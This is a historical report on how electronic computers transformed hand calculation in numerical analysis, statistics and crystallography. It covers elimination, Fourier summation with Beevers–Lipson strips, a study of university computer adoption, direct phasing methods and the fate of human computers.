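# How Numerical Analysis, Statistics and Crystallography Changed After Computers Arrived, and What That Suggests About Checking AI-Generated Research

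## How were calculations done before electronic computers?

Numerical analysis is the study of methods for getting usable numbers from mathematical problems, especially those with no neat formula for the answer. Statistics is used to draw conclusions from data that vary by chance. Crystallographers work out how atoms are arranged in a solid, mostly from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. All three fields depend on long calculations, and between the 1940s and the 2000s electronic computers took over those calculations. Researchers in each field then had to decide when to believe a result that nobody could rework by hand. People who check the proofs, crystal structures and data analyses that AI systems now produce face a similar problem.

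In 1940 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, by hand or with a desk machine. Many were women. Gould's *Computing before Computers* shows two of their tools, a cylindrical slide rule accurate to four figures and a book of seven-figure tables. Adding machines and desk calculators made the work somewhat less tedious, and the better-equipped laboratories also had machines that sorted punched cards and totaled the numbers on them.

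### Solving linear equations

To find the forces in a framework of beams, an engineer has to solve a system of linear equations. Each joint supplies an equation in which the unknown forces, each multiplied by a known number, add up to a known load, and the engineer has to find values that satisfy every equation at once. In 1940 John Atanasoff's *Computing Machine for the Solution of Large Systems of Linear Algebraic Equations* listed nine uses for such systems, including curve fitting, electrical circuits, elastic structures and approximate solutions in quantum mechanics. Atanasoff, who taught mathematics and physics at Iowa State College, wanted money to build an electronic machine to solve them.

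The standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations was elimination. Given 2x + 3y = 8 and 4x + y = 6, subtracting twice the first equation from the second removes x and leaves −5y = −10, so y = 2. Substituting that into the first equation gives x = 1. With N unknowns, removing one means changing about N numbers in each of the N − 1 other equations, and the person calculating had to repeat this for each unknown. The labor therefore grows roughly as the cube of N.

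Atanasoff estimated that an expert human computer needed about eight hours to solve eight linear equations. The work grows with the cube of the number of equations, so twenty should take 125 hours, or about three working weeks. Atanasoff thought it would really take much longer, because a larger system gives more chances for error. People seldom attempted more than ten unknowns. This limit mattered most in physics, where many methods approximate an exact problem with a set of linear equations, and a closer approximation needs more unknowns.

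### Regression and the analysis of variance

Iowa State also had one of the largest statistical laboratories in the United States. *The Statistical Laboratory* (1940), the college's bulletin for prospective students and clients, listed eight "computers and clerks", two computing rooms and more than 175 adding and calculating machines. Staff from any department could ask the laboratory to do their computing. One former student was by then managing the computing room of a poultry department.

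Much of the work came from field trials. Cox, Eckhardt and Cochran analyzed yield tests of 81 crosses of corn. Soil varies across a field, so a cross may do well only because it grew on good ground. To correct for this, the experimenters used lattice designs, which divide the 81 crosses into small blocks of neighboring plots and regroup them differently in each repetition. The analysis of variance then splits the total variation in yield into parts due to the crosses, the blocks and chance. Differences between crosses count as real only if they are large compared with the variation due to chance. A triple lattice with 81 crosses needs at least 243 plots, so someone had to square and add at least 243 yields, total them by cross and by block, and adjust each cross's total for the blocks it had grown in.

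Regression was the other common calculation. It predicts one quantity, such as the price of farmland, from several others, by finding the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Calculus turns that requirement into a system of linear equations, the "normal equations", with one unknown for each weight. With ten explanatory variables, human computers first had to calculate 65 different sums of products, each taken over every record in the data. They then had to solve ten equations, which by Atanasoff's rule took about sixteen hours.

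Grier (2006) explains in *The Origins of Statistical Computing* that a punched-card tabulator of the 1920s could quickly produce the normal equations for a regression but could hardly solve them, so human computers did that part on desk calculators. This limited the size of the regressions people could attempt. When the financier Alfred Cowles wanted regressions with 20 or 30 explanatory variables and thousands of observations, the mathematician H. T. Davis of Indiana University immediately saw that a small laboratory of human computers could not manage it, and urged Cowles to lease punched-card equipment. But the cards did little to speed up solving the equations, and Atanasoff estimated that solving 30 of them would take one person more than 400 hours.

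### Mapping the electrons in a crystal

A crystal is one small box of atoms, the unit cell, repeated over and over. X-rays sent through it come out as many separate beams, and a film or counter records each beam's strength. Electrons scatter the X-rays, so a map of where electrons are concentrated shows where the atoms are.

Crystallographers build that map by adding up waves, a procedure called Fourier summation. Each diffracted beam contributes one wave of electron density running across the cell. For a flat view of the cell, and leaving out a constant factor, the density at a point (x, y) is the sum, over all beams, of

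|F| cos(2π(hx + ky) − φ)

Here h and k are whole numbers that label the beam, |F| is the height of its wave, and φ is its phase, which fixes where the crests fall. The measured strength of the beam gives |F|, but film does not record φ, and this is called the phase problem. In a crystal with a center of symmetry, each beam's phase can only be a plus or a minus sign, but 95 beams still allow 2⁹⁵ combinations of signs, about 4 followed by 28 zeros.

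Until about 1930, crystallographers mostly worked by guessing an arrangement of atoms, calculating the beam strengths it would produce and comparing these with the measured ones. Sayre (1983), in *Structure Determining Methods*, credits the later growth in solving power to splitting the problem in two, first from beam strengths to a map and then from the map to the atoms. The first step required enough phases to draw an initial map. William Duane obtained them for sodium chloride in 1925 by placing a chlorine atom at the origin, which made every sign positive. In 1934 A. L. Patterson showed that a sum using the squares of the |F| values needs no phases, though the resulting map gives the separations between atoms rather than their positions. If that map or a lucky guess located a few atoms, a crystallographer could calculate approximate phases from them, draw a new map, find more atoms in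 it and repeat the process.

Every round took two calculations. Gould works out their size for a small problem with a flat view of 10 atoms, 200 measured beams and a map of 1,000 points. Calculating the beams from the atoms takes 10 × 200 = 2,000 terms, because each atom contributes to each beam. Calculating the map from the beams takes 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 terms, because each beam contributes to each point.

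In 1932, Arnold Beevers and Henry Lipson, then research students in Liverpool, set out to map the structure of copper sulfate by hand. Lipson recalled in *Personal Reminiscences* that they had 95 beams and needed to calculate more than 500 points. Beevers took 40 minutes to calculate one point as a trial, and they estimated that the whole map would take about eight months at 20 hours a week. These figures are inconsistent, since 500 points at that speed would take about 17 weeks. *How did they do that?*, a later history published by the International Union of Crystallography, gives 90 minutes a point, 1,000 points and about a year. By either account, they faced months of arithmetic for a single flat view of a fairly simple crystal. At Beevers's trial speed of about 25 seconds a term, Gould's 200,000 terms would take about 1,400 hours.

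They finished in one month instead of eight by writing sine curves on long strips of paper and reading the numbers off in a fixed order. Lipson then found a way to split each cosine so that the same partial sums could be used for many points, and laboratories around the world received printed sets of strips with the numbers already worked out. Calculating by hand was still slow. Two later research students, learning the method on a simple projection of hexamethylbenzene, took a week to do it even with the strips.

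The finished map gave only approximate atomic positions. The next step, refinement, adjusted the model to fit the measurements as closely as possible. This could be done by least squares, as in regression, and crystallographers were trying it by 1941. Ten atoms in a two-dimensional view have twenty coordinates, so each round of adjustment required solving a new system of twenty linear equations, the size that Atanasoff put at 125 hours. According to Gould, crystallographers instead used an approximation that split the large system into a series of two-by-two systems.

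### Catching mistakes

The simplest safeguard was to do the calculation twice, ideally with two people who did not see each other's figures. Lipson and Beevers improved on this a little by summing their copper sulfate map again along the other axis, which took two weeks. The numbers then came up in a different order, so the same mistake was unlikely to recur. The two maps agreed surprisingly well, but the repeat tested only the arithmetic because both maps used the same 95 measurements and the same signs.

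Having two workers do the same calculation doesn't catch the error when both start from the same wrong number. Davis once found that the Indiana computers had used the wrong values in an optics calculation for a physicist, so he persuaded the physicist to run the experiment again with those values.

Doing everything twice also doubles the work, and computers had quicker checks they could make along the way. In elimination, they could carry an extra column holding the sum of each row. The two equations above have rows 2, 3, 8 and 4, 1, 6, with sums 13 and 11. Subtracting twice the first row from the second gives 0, −5, −10, and doing the same to the sums gives 11 − 26 = −15, which is the sum of the new row. A mismatch would have revealed a mistake in that row. Crystallographers totaled the rows of their Fourier sums in the same way because, as IUCr notes, mistakes were easy to make. Mary Clem,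 the lead human computer at Iowa State, looked for sums that had to be zero if the earlier work was right. She thought she noticed them when others had not because she had no training as a mathematician.

The usual check on printed tables of functions was differencing. Take the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343. Subtracting each number from the next, then repeating this twice on the results, gives a row in which every entry is 6. If a clerk has written 126 instead of 125, that row becomes 6, 7, 3, 9. Even an error of one unit in a smooth table makes the differences visibly irregular, and the position of the irregularity shows which entry is wrong.

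Machines also reduced errors. In *Punched card and calculating machine methods for analyzing lattice experiments*, Homeyer, Clem and Federer (1947) recommended punched cards, holding that they materially reduced both the time needed and the chance of error, especially for trials of more than about 150 plots. A clerk could still check the machine's result by running the cards again or adding up one column at a desk.

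### What electronic machines changed

In the mid-1940s the economist Wassily Leontief used the Harvard Mark II, an electromechanical machine, to invert a 39 by 39 matrix, a task closely related to solving 39 equations but several times longer. Backhouse and Cherrier (2017), in *It's computers, stupid!*, report that it took six weeks and baskets full of punched paper tape. By Atanasoff's rule, a human computer would have needed more than 900 hours to solve 39 equations once, so the Mark II was a modest advance.

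The US Army paid for the ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which its builders unveiled in 1946. It ran about a thousand times faster than electromechanical machines, according to *Crystallographic computing*, a teaching text from Spain's national research council (CSIC). If only arithmetic speed mattered, Leontief's six weeks would shrink to about an hour. Within two years there were stored-program computers, which hold their instructions in memory along with their numbers. They can run a long calculation unattended and switch to another job as soon as someone loads new instructions. Computers made it possible to solve problems that had been impractical before. CSIC's example is a large unit cell whose map needs a billion points, each a sum of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of terms.

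For a while after computers arrived, people still did some calculations by hand. In 1954 economists moved part of the estimation of the Klein–Goldberger model, an early statistical model of the US economy, from desk calculators to a computer. They did the rest manually, Backhouse and Cherrier explain, partly to keep the job manageable and partly to check its accuracy. This could not last, because one day's run at ENIAC's speed matched nearly three years of round-the-clock work by an electromechanical machine, and no group of people with desk calculators was going to repeat that. The intermediate figures also stayed inside the machine, so nobody would notice a row that failed to add up, or see rounding error, the small error made each time a machine stores a value with a limited number of digits, build up over millions of steps. Running the program again was easy, but it would repeat any mistake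 in the program.

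## How quickly did computers change research, and in which fields?

By 1971, 184 American universities had installed about 2,200 computers, though in the late 1940s Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark II, had thought there would never be enough work for more than one or two. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, the economists Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) counted these computers using 82 old surveys of university computers and about 10,000 pages from university archives. They then matched the computers to publication records to find out how much research changed once a campus had one, and in which subjects.

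For most of two decades, whether scientists could use a computer depended largely on where they worked, because the machines were expensive. A UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer, cost $1.5 million in 1951. New York University got one in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, and the University of Chicago got one in 1958 as a gift from its maker. MIT and George Washington University had the first computers in 1951, and by 1969 every research-intensive university had one. Borrowing time elsewhere helped little. Oregon State had a link to a machine at UCLA for at most an hour and a half a day, and some of its faculty traveled to Los Angeles to debug their programs.

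### Which fields took up the machines

To find papers that used computers, Aldighieri and Malpassi searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly publications, for terms such as "digital computer", "high-speed computer" and "Fortran". About 2.3% of the searchable papers contained one. Adding the word "computer" raised the share to 4.9%, but in older papers that word can mean a person, so they ran the analysis with and without it. They also used large language models to classify 1.3 million full texts, and the models marked 3.5% as using or mentioning a computer. Both methods made few mistakes on 200 hand-labeled papers.

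The flags are a crude measure of computer use. The language models classed 29% of the flagged papers as mentioning computers only in passing, and the catalog had searchable text for only 73% of the papers from the sample universities. Authors also named early, unusual machines more readily than later, ordinary ones, so the search probably misses more use in later years.

Papers mentioning computers started to appear as soon as a campus had a machine. By the tenth year, a university was publishing about 25 more of them annually, roughly 10% of its searchable output. The physical sciences produced over 70% of the papers mentioning computers but only 40% of all searchable papers. In mathematics, the main users were numerical analysts and statisticians.

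How much a field relied on calculation during the Second World War predicted much of its later computer use. Aldighieri and Malpassi measured this reliance by the share of each field's 1940–1944 papers that contained terms such as "desk calculator", "slide rule", "normal equations" or "least squares". That share accounts for 72% of the variation in computer use in the early 1960s across 26 broad fields, and 36% across 252 narrower subfields.

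The historian Jon Agar had reached a similar conclusion from case studies. In *What Difference Did Computers Make?* (2006), he compared early computer users in microphysics (the study of subatomic particles), X-ray crystallography and natural history, and added government administration as a kind of unacknowledged social science. He chose the early years because computers were new enough for scientists to reflect on what was changing. Agar argued that only disciplines that already had working routines for calculation adopted computers in the 1950s.

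The copper sulfate strips suggest why routines would matter, because once Lipson and Beevers had reduced a map to looking up numbers and adding them in a fixed order, they were close to having a program. Particle physicists had organized their work in a comparable way. According to *Human Computers as Instruments*, scanners, workers who reduced and analyzed experimental data, were common in large physics laboratories during and after the Second World War.

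The two studies agree that computers entered where organized calculation already existed, but Agar makes the stronger claim. Agar treats existing routines as a requirement, while the American figures show a tendency with many exceptions among subfields. Counting words like "slide rule" also detects calculation without showing whether anyone had organized it. The studies overlap mostly in physics and crystallography. The American data include no government offices, and too few life-science papers mentioned calculation before 1945 or used computers in the early 1960s to test the idea well.

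Having the routines was not always enough to get a computer. The statistics department at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, analyzed field trials much as Iowa State's laboratory did. It acquired an Elliott 401 computer in the 1950s, but Parolini, a historian, finds that it needed the support of its head's contacts from wartime operational research. Aldighieri and Malpassi have data only for the United States, so this report relies mainly on cases like this one for other countries.

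### Separating the computer's effect from everything else

Papers that mention computers receive about 20% more citations than other papers, after controlling for author, year, university and topic, and are nearly 50% more likely to rank among the top 1%. This doesn't prove that computers caused the difference. Researchers may have saved scarce machine time for their best problems, and those who adopted computers were already publishing more and receiving more citations before their universities had one.

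Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore used a triple-differences design. Within each broad domain, such as the physical sciences, they split the subfields into an "exposed" half, which had done more calculation before 1945, and a less exposed half. They then tested whether the exposed half pulled ahead after a university got a computer, and by more than it did at universities still waiting for one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that university A installs a computer in 1955 and university B still has none in 1965. Over those ten years, A's exposed subfields grow from 100 papers a year to 150 and its other subfields from 100 to 120, so the exposed subfields end up 25% ahead. At B, the exposed subfields grow from 100 to 130 and the others from 100 to 125, a lead of 4%. Dividing 1.25 by 1.04 gives about 1.20, so the estimated effect of the computer is an increase of about 20% in papers from exposed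 subfields.

A general increase in A's budget would cancel out because it would lift both halves of A, and a national boom in physics would cancel out because it would also lift the exposed subfields at B. The design can't remove the effect of money that went specifically to a university's calculating subjects at about the time its computer arrived. Aldighieri and Malpassi reply that universities often paid for computers from gifts, equipment grants and dedicated fundraising, separately from their research budgets. This is reassuring about Chicago's gift but less so about New York University's joint venture, since the Atomic Energy Commission had an obvious interest in physics.

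The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison group. The standard regression also compares new adopters with universities that adopted earlier and whose output of computer papers is still accelerating, and it treats their acceleration as a background trend. Applied to these records, it implies that installing a computer reduced a university's computer papers by about two a year. Comparing adopters only with universities that had no computer yet gives an increase of more than five, which fits the raw counts. But this leaves fewer comparisons. Every university in the sample had a computer by 1969, so the ten-year estimates can come only from those that installed one by 1958.

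### How much research changed

The table gives the main results. The two domain rows come from the triple-difference design and show how much exposed subfields grew relative to the others within a decade. The two subfield rows come from a simpler comparison of universities, one subfield at a time, and show total growth.

| Group | Publications | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences, exposed subfields relative to others | +15% | +22% |
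| Social sciences, exposed subfields relative to others | +10% | +32% |
| Subfields with much calculation before 1945 (90th percentile) | +31% | +51% |
| Subfields with little calculation before 1945 (10th percentile) | +17% | +24% |

The relative figures could understate the total effect of computers because they leave out any benefit to the less exposed subfields. The total figures could overstate it. Subjects that did little arithmetic gained 17%, which could mean that computers helped nearly everyone, or that universities installing computers were growing anyway. The gap between 31% and 17% is better evidence than either number alone, because general growth would produce it only if it favored subjects that had relied more on slide rules and least squares during the war.

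These output and citation figures count every paper the catalog assigns to a subfield, so they don't depend on the flags for computer use. They still rely on the catalog, which records where authors worked for only about 10% of its papers from 1940 to 1970. In the life and health sciences, the estimates are too noisy to show an effect either way.

The kind of research changed as well. Aldighieri and Malpassi had a language model sort 177,243 papers into empirical work, theory, methods, simulation and other, then trained a second model on those labels to sort papers without full text. After a university installed a computer, the empirical share of its papers fell while the shares for methods and simulation rose. The theory share seems to have risen too, but that estimate is imprecise. Simulation grew from almost nothing and made up only 1.1% of the classified work from 1951 to 1969. The number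 of empirical papers kept growing, but more slowly than the rest. Regression-heavy social science came later, and empirical researchers who used computers in this period often did so to process measurements, as in a project that screened children for heart disease from taped heart sounds.

### A shortage of calculation or of ideas?

Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that the ideas already existed and that computers made the necessary calculations practical. Weather forecasting is their clearest example. Lewis Fry Richardson published a full method for calculating the weather in 1922, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough for the forecasts to be useful. The first successful numerical forecast came in 1950, when Jule Charney and colleagues ran one on the ENIAC. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac said that quantum mechanics supplied the laws of chemistry, but that the equations were too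 complicated to solve. Researchers began using computers for molecular calculations based on those equations in the early 1950s.

They also looked for revived ideas in the reference lists of computer papers. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts few citations for years and then many, and researchers score papers by how long the quiet period lasted and how few citations they received during it. The works that computer papers cite score about 20% higher on average than those cited in comparable papers. The oldest reference in a computer paper is also 1.3 years older, against an average age of about 20 years. The age difference is weak evidence, because computer papers list about two more references than others, and a longer list tends to include an older paper. The higher average score is harder to explain by the length of the list.

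Crystallography fits the argument only in part. John Kendrew's 1958 map of myoglobin, the first three-dimensional structure of a protein, needed Fourier sums that nobody could have done by hand, so Kendrew used the EDSAC computer at Cambridge. But the sums also needed phases, and finding those for a protein required a new idea rather than a faster computer. Max Perutz showed in the early 1950s how to do it by attaching heavy atoms to the molecules.

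Computers gave economists some techniques they had "only dreamed of" and others they had not thought of, including simulation, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How the Computer Transformed Economics and Didn't*. Aldighieri and Malpassi, by contrast, count simulation among the approaches that scientists already understood but could not carry out. Both could be right, since a physicist in 1950 already had equations to solve and an economist often did not. Tedre and Denning, two computer scientists, hold that computing changed the practices of science first and its principles later. If so, a study that stops around 1970 would mostly cover the change in practice, and its conclusion about ideas may not hold for later decades.

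### Why the gains came early

Economists call an innovation with uses across many industries a general-purpose technology. Aldighieri and Malpassi give the steam engine and electric power as examples in *General Purpose Technologies and the Evolution of Science* (2025), an earlier presentation of the project. In the usual account, the gains take decades because people first have to reorganize their work around the technology. The economist Paul David argued this in 1990 using the example of electricity, which raised productivity in American factories only slowly, as owners rebuilt their plants to suit electric motors.

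University computers increased research output within years of installation. Aldighieri and Malpassi attribute this to the stock of problems that researchers already knew how to set up, and they expect AI to help most in sciences that lack what it supplies. The contrast with factories is partly due to measurement. David was concerned with output per worker across an economy, while Aldighieri and Malpassi count papers and citations, which a physicist can produce without rebuilding anything. They also measure from the date a machine arrived on campus. Counting from the ENIAC's unveiling in 1946, computers took 23 years to reach every university in the sample.

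Skills offer another explanation. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, argue that economies adjust slowly when an innovation mainly benefits work whose skills differ greatly from those used elsewhere, because the change has to wait for younger people to enter that work. In the exposed sciences, researchers already knew how to turn a problem into a long series of sums, so learning to program was a smaller step for them than for most people. Consistent with this, scientists who published computer papers had been publishing for longer, on average, than those who didn't, although a longer career also gave them more chances to mention a computer.

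## Which skills lost their value, and what became of the people who had them?

Skill at doing sums by hand lost its value after computers arrived, though more slowly than the speed of the machines would suggest. The skill of turning a problem into a long series of sums kept its value because programmers still had to do it. The dates in the table are rough because old and new methods were often both in use for ten or twenty years.

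| Skill | What replaced it | Period of change |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at a desk machine | Punched-card machines, then electronic computers | 1940s to late 1960s |
| Making and using printed tables of functions | Programs that work out each value when they need it | 1950s and 1960s |
| Mapping crystals with paper strips | Fourier summation programs | 1950s to 1970s |
| Building special machines for crystallography | General-purpose digital computers | 1950s |
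| Solving equations by relaxation | Programs that correct the equations in a fixed order | 1950s |
| Choosing experimental designs for easy arithmetic | General least-squares programs | 1960s and 1970s |
| Working out phases by hand | Programs that try many sets of phases | 1970s |

### Tables and paper strips

Table-making was partly mechanized before the Second World War. In 1928 L. J. Comrie, a New Zealander at Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, used punched-card machines to calculate the main terms of the moon's motion from 1935 to 2000. Early electronic computers made tables too, and Rothamsted's statisticians listed this among the uses of their Elliott 401. But a printed table is useful only if looking up a value is easier than calculating it. According to IUCr, crystallographers could get sines and cosines only from tables or slide rules until the 1960s. After that, their programs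 could calculate them.

The Beevers–Lipson strips, which grew out of the copper sulfate work, lasted longer. For a crystal with a center of symmetry, each term of the Fourier sum is F cos 2π(hx + ky), where F is the height of the wave with a plus or minus sign for its phase. Every term mixes x with y, so a person would have to start afresh at each point. Lipson got around this with an identity from school trigonometry:

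cos 2π(hx + ky) = cos 2πhx cos 2πky − sin 2πhx sin 2πky

For a given y, the first stage sums F cos 2πky and F sin 2πky separately over all the beams that share one value of h. Neither sum depends on x, so both can be reused for every point in that row of the map. The second stage multiplies them by cos 2πhx and sin 2πhx and combines the results over all values of h. This replaces one two-dimensional sum with two sets of one-dimensional sums.

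For a flat view with 200 beams (10 values of h by 20 of k) and a map of 1,000 points (a 25 by 40 grid), the first stage takes 16,000 terms and the second 20,000. The total is 36,000 terms instead of 200,000.

The strips also removed the need to multiply. Each one listed the values of a single wave at 6-degree steps, already multiplied by its height, so the user only had to pick out the right strips, lay them one below another and add the columns. An example from the British Crystallographic Association has waves of height 46, −35, 28 and −19, with h running from 0 to 3. The first column adds up to 20, and the column at 30 degrees, which holds 46, −30, 14 and 0, adds up to 30. The final version had about 4,000 strips. Most users added in their heads because they found it faster and more accurate than using a mechanical calculator.

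Laboratories bought over 500 sets between 1948 and 1970, nearly all of them after stored-program computers existed and most after crystallographers had started using computers. According to History of Information, John Bennett and John Kendrew described their Fourier sums on Cambridge's EDSAC at a conference in July 1951. Two years later, Ahmed and Cruickshank reported that a computer in Manchester had taken 73 minutes to do calculations that took 63 hours with punched cards.

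Crystallographers kept using strips because a box of them was always available and few people could get at a computer. Cranswick's (2008) history of crystallographic software, *Busting out of crystallography's Sisyphean prison*, quotes a 1961 account of three-dimensional calculations delayed by up to two years for lack of a suitable machine. Crystallographers from Leeds worked at night on the local electricity board's punched-card equipment, and a Dutch crystallographer did the same on an Amsterdam bank's IBM machine.

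The boxes have almost vanished. A colleague threw away the prototype set of sine strips when the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department, moved in 1974. The manual skill has disappeared, but many Fourier programs still use the idea behind it, Lipson's way of splitting the sum.

### A bureau or a machine of one's own

In 1939 Beevers published a paper on a machine for summing Fourier series, and the comments printed with it turned into an argument over who should do a scientist's arithmetic. The Admiralty had dismissed Comrie from the Almanac Office, and by then he was running a commercial computing service in London. He had let Beevers investigate whether punched-card machines could do the job. Beevers agreed that selecting and adding strips of numbers was exactly what they did, but he rejected them because the adding machine cost too much for a laboratory and a central bureau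 would need several days to return even the simplest map. He also objected that the calculation would no longer be under "the direct control of the investigator".

Comrie replied that designing a special machine would cost at least as much once the designer's time was counted. He argued that a single central machine could be kept busy and in good repair. He also said that a scientist's job was to plan, make and interpret observations, and that people who were good with instruments were not always good with numbers. Comrie was selling the service, and Beevers had a machine to promote.

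Comrie was right about the equipment. When Linus Pauling of Caltech asked for money to build a mechanical Fourier machine, one of the reviewers, the astronomer Wallace Eckert, recommended IBM punched-card machines instead. Pauling agreed, and in 1941 Caltech published the first crystal structure calculated that way. Maps that took several days with strips took five to seven hours on the machines. In wartime Britain, Comrie's company worked out the punched-card method for Dorothy Hodgkin's study of penicillin. The calculations ran at night on a machine that tracked ships' cargoes by day. Hodgkin said in 1945 that finding the essential structure was the crystallographer's job, while refinement could go to professional human computers.

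Ray Pepinsky took Beevers's route further than anyone. His X-RAC displayed a contour map of the electron density on a screen. It was an analogue computer, a machine that represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Students in Auburn, Alabama, built all of it in the late 1940s and even wound the transformers. Pepinsky offered the plans to European laboratories from 1951, and in 1961 he still regretted that nobody had built a copy. By Cranswick's count, 5 of the 20 papers in the volume from the 1950 crystallographic computing conference were about analogue computers, compared with 2 of 29 from the 1960 meeting and none of 50 from 1969.

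Little of this skill could move into software, because X-RAC's design depended on its circuits. When Rothamsted replaced the Elliott 401, its statisticians also had to adapt their programs to the new machine, but a method written down as a list of steps could at least be rewritten for another computer.

After the special machines fell out of use, researchers still wanted the control that Beevers had sought. Yates, the head of statistics at Rothamsted, wanted computing equipment "on the spot" so that researchers could try out methods and see results as they appeared. Crystallographers got this in the late 1980s and 1990s with personal computers, which Cranswick thinks finally gave them the control requested in the 1939 paper.

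### Methods that suited a person at a desk

Other methods lost their value because they had been designed around what people do well. Relaxation, which the engineer Richard Southwell developed in the 1930s for frameworks of beams, starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects whichever equation has the largest error. For example, to solve 4x + y = 6 and 2x + 3y = 8, we can start by guessing that x and y are both 0. The left sides then fall short by 6 and 8. The second shortfall is larger, so we raise y by 3, a convenient round number, and the shortfalls become 3 and −1. Raising x by 1 makes them −1 and −3, and lowering y by 1 makes both zero, so three easy steps give x = 1 and y = 2. The skill was in seeing which equation to correct next and how far to overshoot.

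A computer gains little from working this way, because it has to look through all thousand equations to find the worst one, and it could correct them all in about the same time. Programs therefore went through the equations in a fixed order. Three passes over this pair give 1.014 and 1.991, which is less neat than the human solution, but further passes take almost no time. Programs did keep the overshooting, and around 1950 David Young and Stanley Frankel separately worked out how far a program should overshoot at each step. Frankel knew hand calculation well, having helped set up the first computing group at Los Alamos, as *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) describes.

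Statisticians were similarly skilled at planning experiments so that the results would be easy to analyze. Suppose one plot gets no fertilizer, one gets nitrogen, one gets phosphate and one gets both, and they yield 20, 26, 24 and 34. Nitrogen adds 6 without phosphate and 10 with it, an average of 8. Nobody has to solve any equations, because the design is balanced and the effect of phosphate cancels out. When a plot was lost, the effect no longer canceled out, so statisticians filled the gap with an estimated yield to keep using the easy formulas.

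Yates also had a quick routine for larger experiments of this type. It adds the yields in pairs, then subtracts them in pairs, which gives 46, 58, 6 and 10. Repeating the step on those numbers gives 104, 16, 12 and 4. These are the grand total, the nitrogen effect, the phosphate effect and the extra effect of using both, though each must still be divided by a fixed number. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, one of the most widely used computer algorithms, which speeds up the kind of wave sums that crystallographers do. Yates's routine, a shortcut for desk calculators, was an ancestor of the algorithm, and their paper opened by citing it.

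Computers did not immediately free statisticians from standard designs. Parolini (2012), in *The Computerization of the Rothamsted Statistics Department*, finds that the department's first programs covered the common designs and could handle any trial that fitted one. An experimenter with an unusual layout presumably still needed someone to do the calculations by hand. General least-squares programs later removed that constraint, because they can solve the equations for an unbalanced experiment as easily as for a balanced one. Balanced designs remain useful because they usually give more precise comparisons from the same number of plots.

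### Working out phases by hand

Finding phases took reasoning as well as arithmetic. Direct methods recover the phases from the beam strengths alone, using the fact that electron density is never negative and gathers around separate atoms. In a crystal with a center of symmetry, these properties link the signs of strong beams whose labels add up, such as (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). If the first is plus and the second minus, the third is probably minus. A crystallographer could start from a few known signs and deduce others, using letters for any signs still in doubt and checking for contradictions.

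MULTAN, a program from 1970, replaced much of this reasoning with repetition. It assumed a set of starting phases, extended them with a formula that Jerome Karle and Herbert Hauptman published in 1956, scored the result and tried another set. If a dozen signs were enough to fix all the others, there would be 4,096 sets to try, too many to work through by hand but easy for a computer. According to *Small Molecule Computing*, a set of slides by the Oxford crystallographer David Watkin, programs of this kind soon displaced most other methods for small molecules, though some people were still solving structures by hand in 1976.

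Watkin writes that fast computers, random starting points and good tests for false solutions "made much of the theoretical development of the previous decades redundant". This is one practitioner's judgment, and he does not say which theories he has in mind. They can't include the Karle–Hauptman formula, because MULTAN depended on it. The most likely candidates are methods for getting the most out of a few carefully chosen phases, which mattered less once a program could make thousands of bad guesses and still succeed.

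In 1961 Vand and Niggli considered generating random structures and comparing each with the measured beams, but thought the chance of a close enough match was too low. In 1994 Weeks, DeTitta and Hauptman described Shake-and-Bake, which starts from randomly placed atoms and then improves the phases, so the first guess doesn't need to be close. Hauptman had shared the 1985 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for direct methods, and was now helping to develop the approach that, according to Watkin, displaced much of the older theory.

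Faster computers also revived an old idea. Fred Ordway of the US National Bureau of Standards wrote in 1952 that he had coded, but not yet tried, a procedure that repeatedly recalculated the map and removed its negative regions. Charge flipping, which Oszlányi and Sütő introduced in 2004, works similarly and became a standard technique. Watkin thinks Ordway almost discovered it. Computing power therefore made some theorists' ideas more valuable and others less, and nobody in 1952 could have predicted which would gain.

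### What happened to the human computers

Many people who had computed by hand became programmers or machine operators. The hand-computing group at Los Alamos in spring 1943 consisted of about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists. *Trinity by the Numbers* describes women there and elsewhere moving on to electronic machines in the 1940s and 1950s. Six women programmed the ENIAC's ballistics calculations, but the Army never introduced them to the public, as *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) recounts.

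The best evidence about later careers comes from the Cavendish, which hired "Computors" in the 1950s and 1960s, at first to calculate by hand and then to help with programming. *The Cavendish Computors* (Allan, 2022) follows those in radio astronomy, where researchers used the same kind of Fourier sums as crystallographers to combine signals from separate antennas. On the blog vla22, Allan lists crystallography among the three Cavendish groups that hired computors, but the individual stories are mostly from astronomy.

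Some of the people with these skills did well. Judy Bailey, a technical officer with the radio astronomers, became deputy director of the university's computing service. Elizabeth Waldram wrote the program that put radio sources back in their correct positions on the sky after the main calculation. In the early 1960s she worked 10 to 15 hours a week around her childcare, which the group allowed because programmers were scarce. Ruth Feinstein, who worked for the university's Mathematical Laboratory, designed and ran the program behind a landmark 1961 paper with David Wheeler, but she left shortly after marrying. Allan's blog post *EDSAC99* (2019) quotes her recollection that women "were expected to stop working when you had a baby". Comrie had complained in the 1930s that the civil service's ban on married women wasted their training.

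Others left almost no trace. A Mrs J. Sandos did most of the analysis for two 1957 papers, one of which needed 15 hours of EDSAC time and over two million operations. She probably also prepared the punched tapes, which had to be free of errors. Nobody in the group can remember her. In 2025 or 2026 the laboratory's magazine could not identify another woman, whose program had revealed the rotation of a galaxy. An alumnus had described her only as a "lady", and the records were too poor to settle who she was, according to the editors' note to CavMag's *On Margaret Hamilton and Authorship*.

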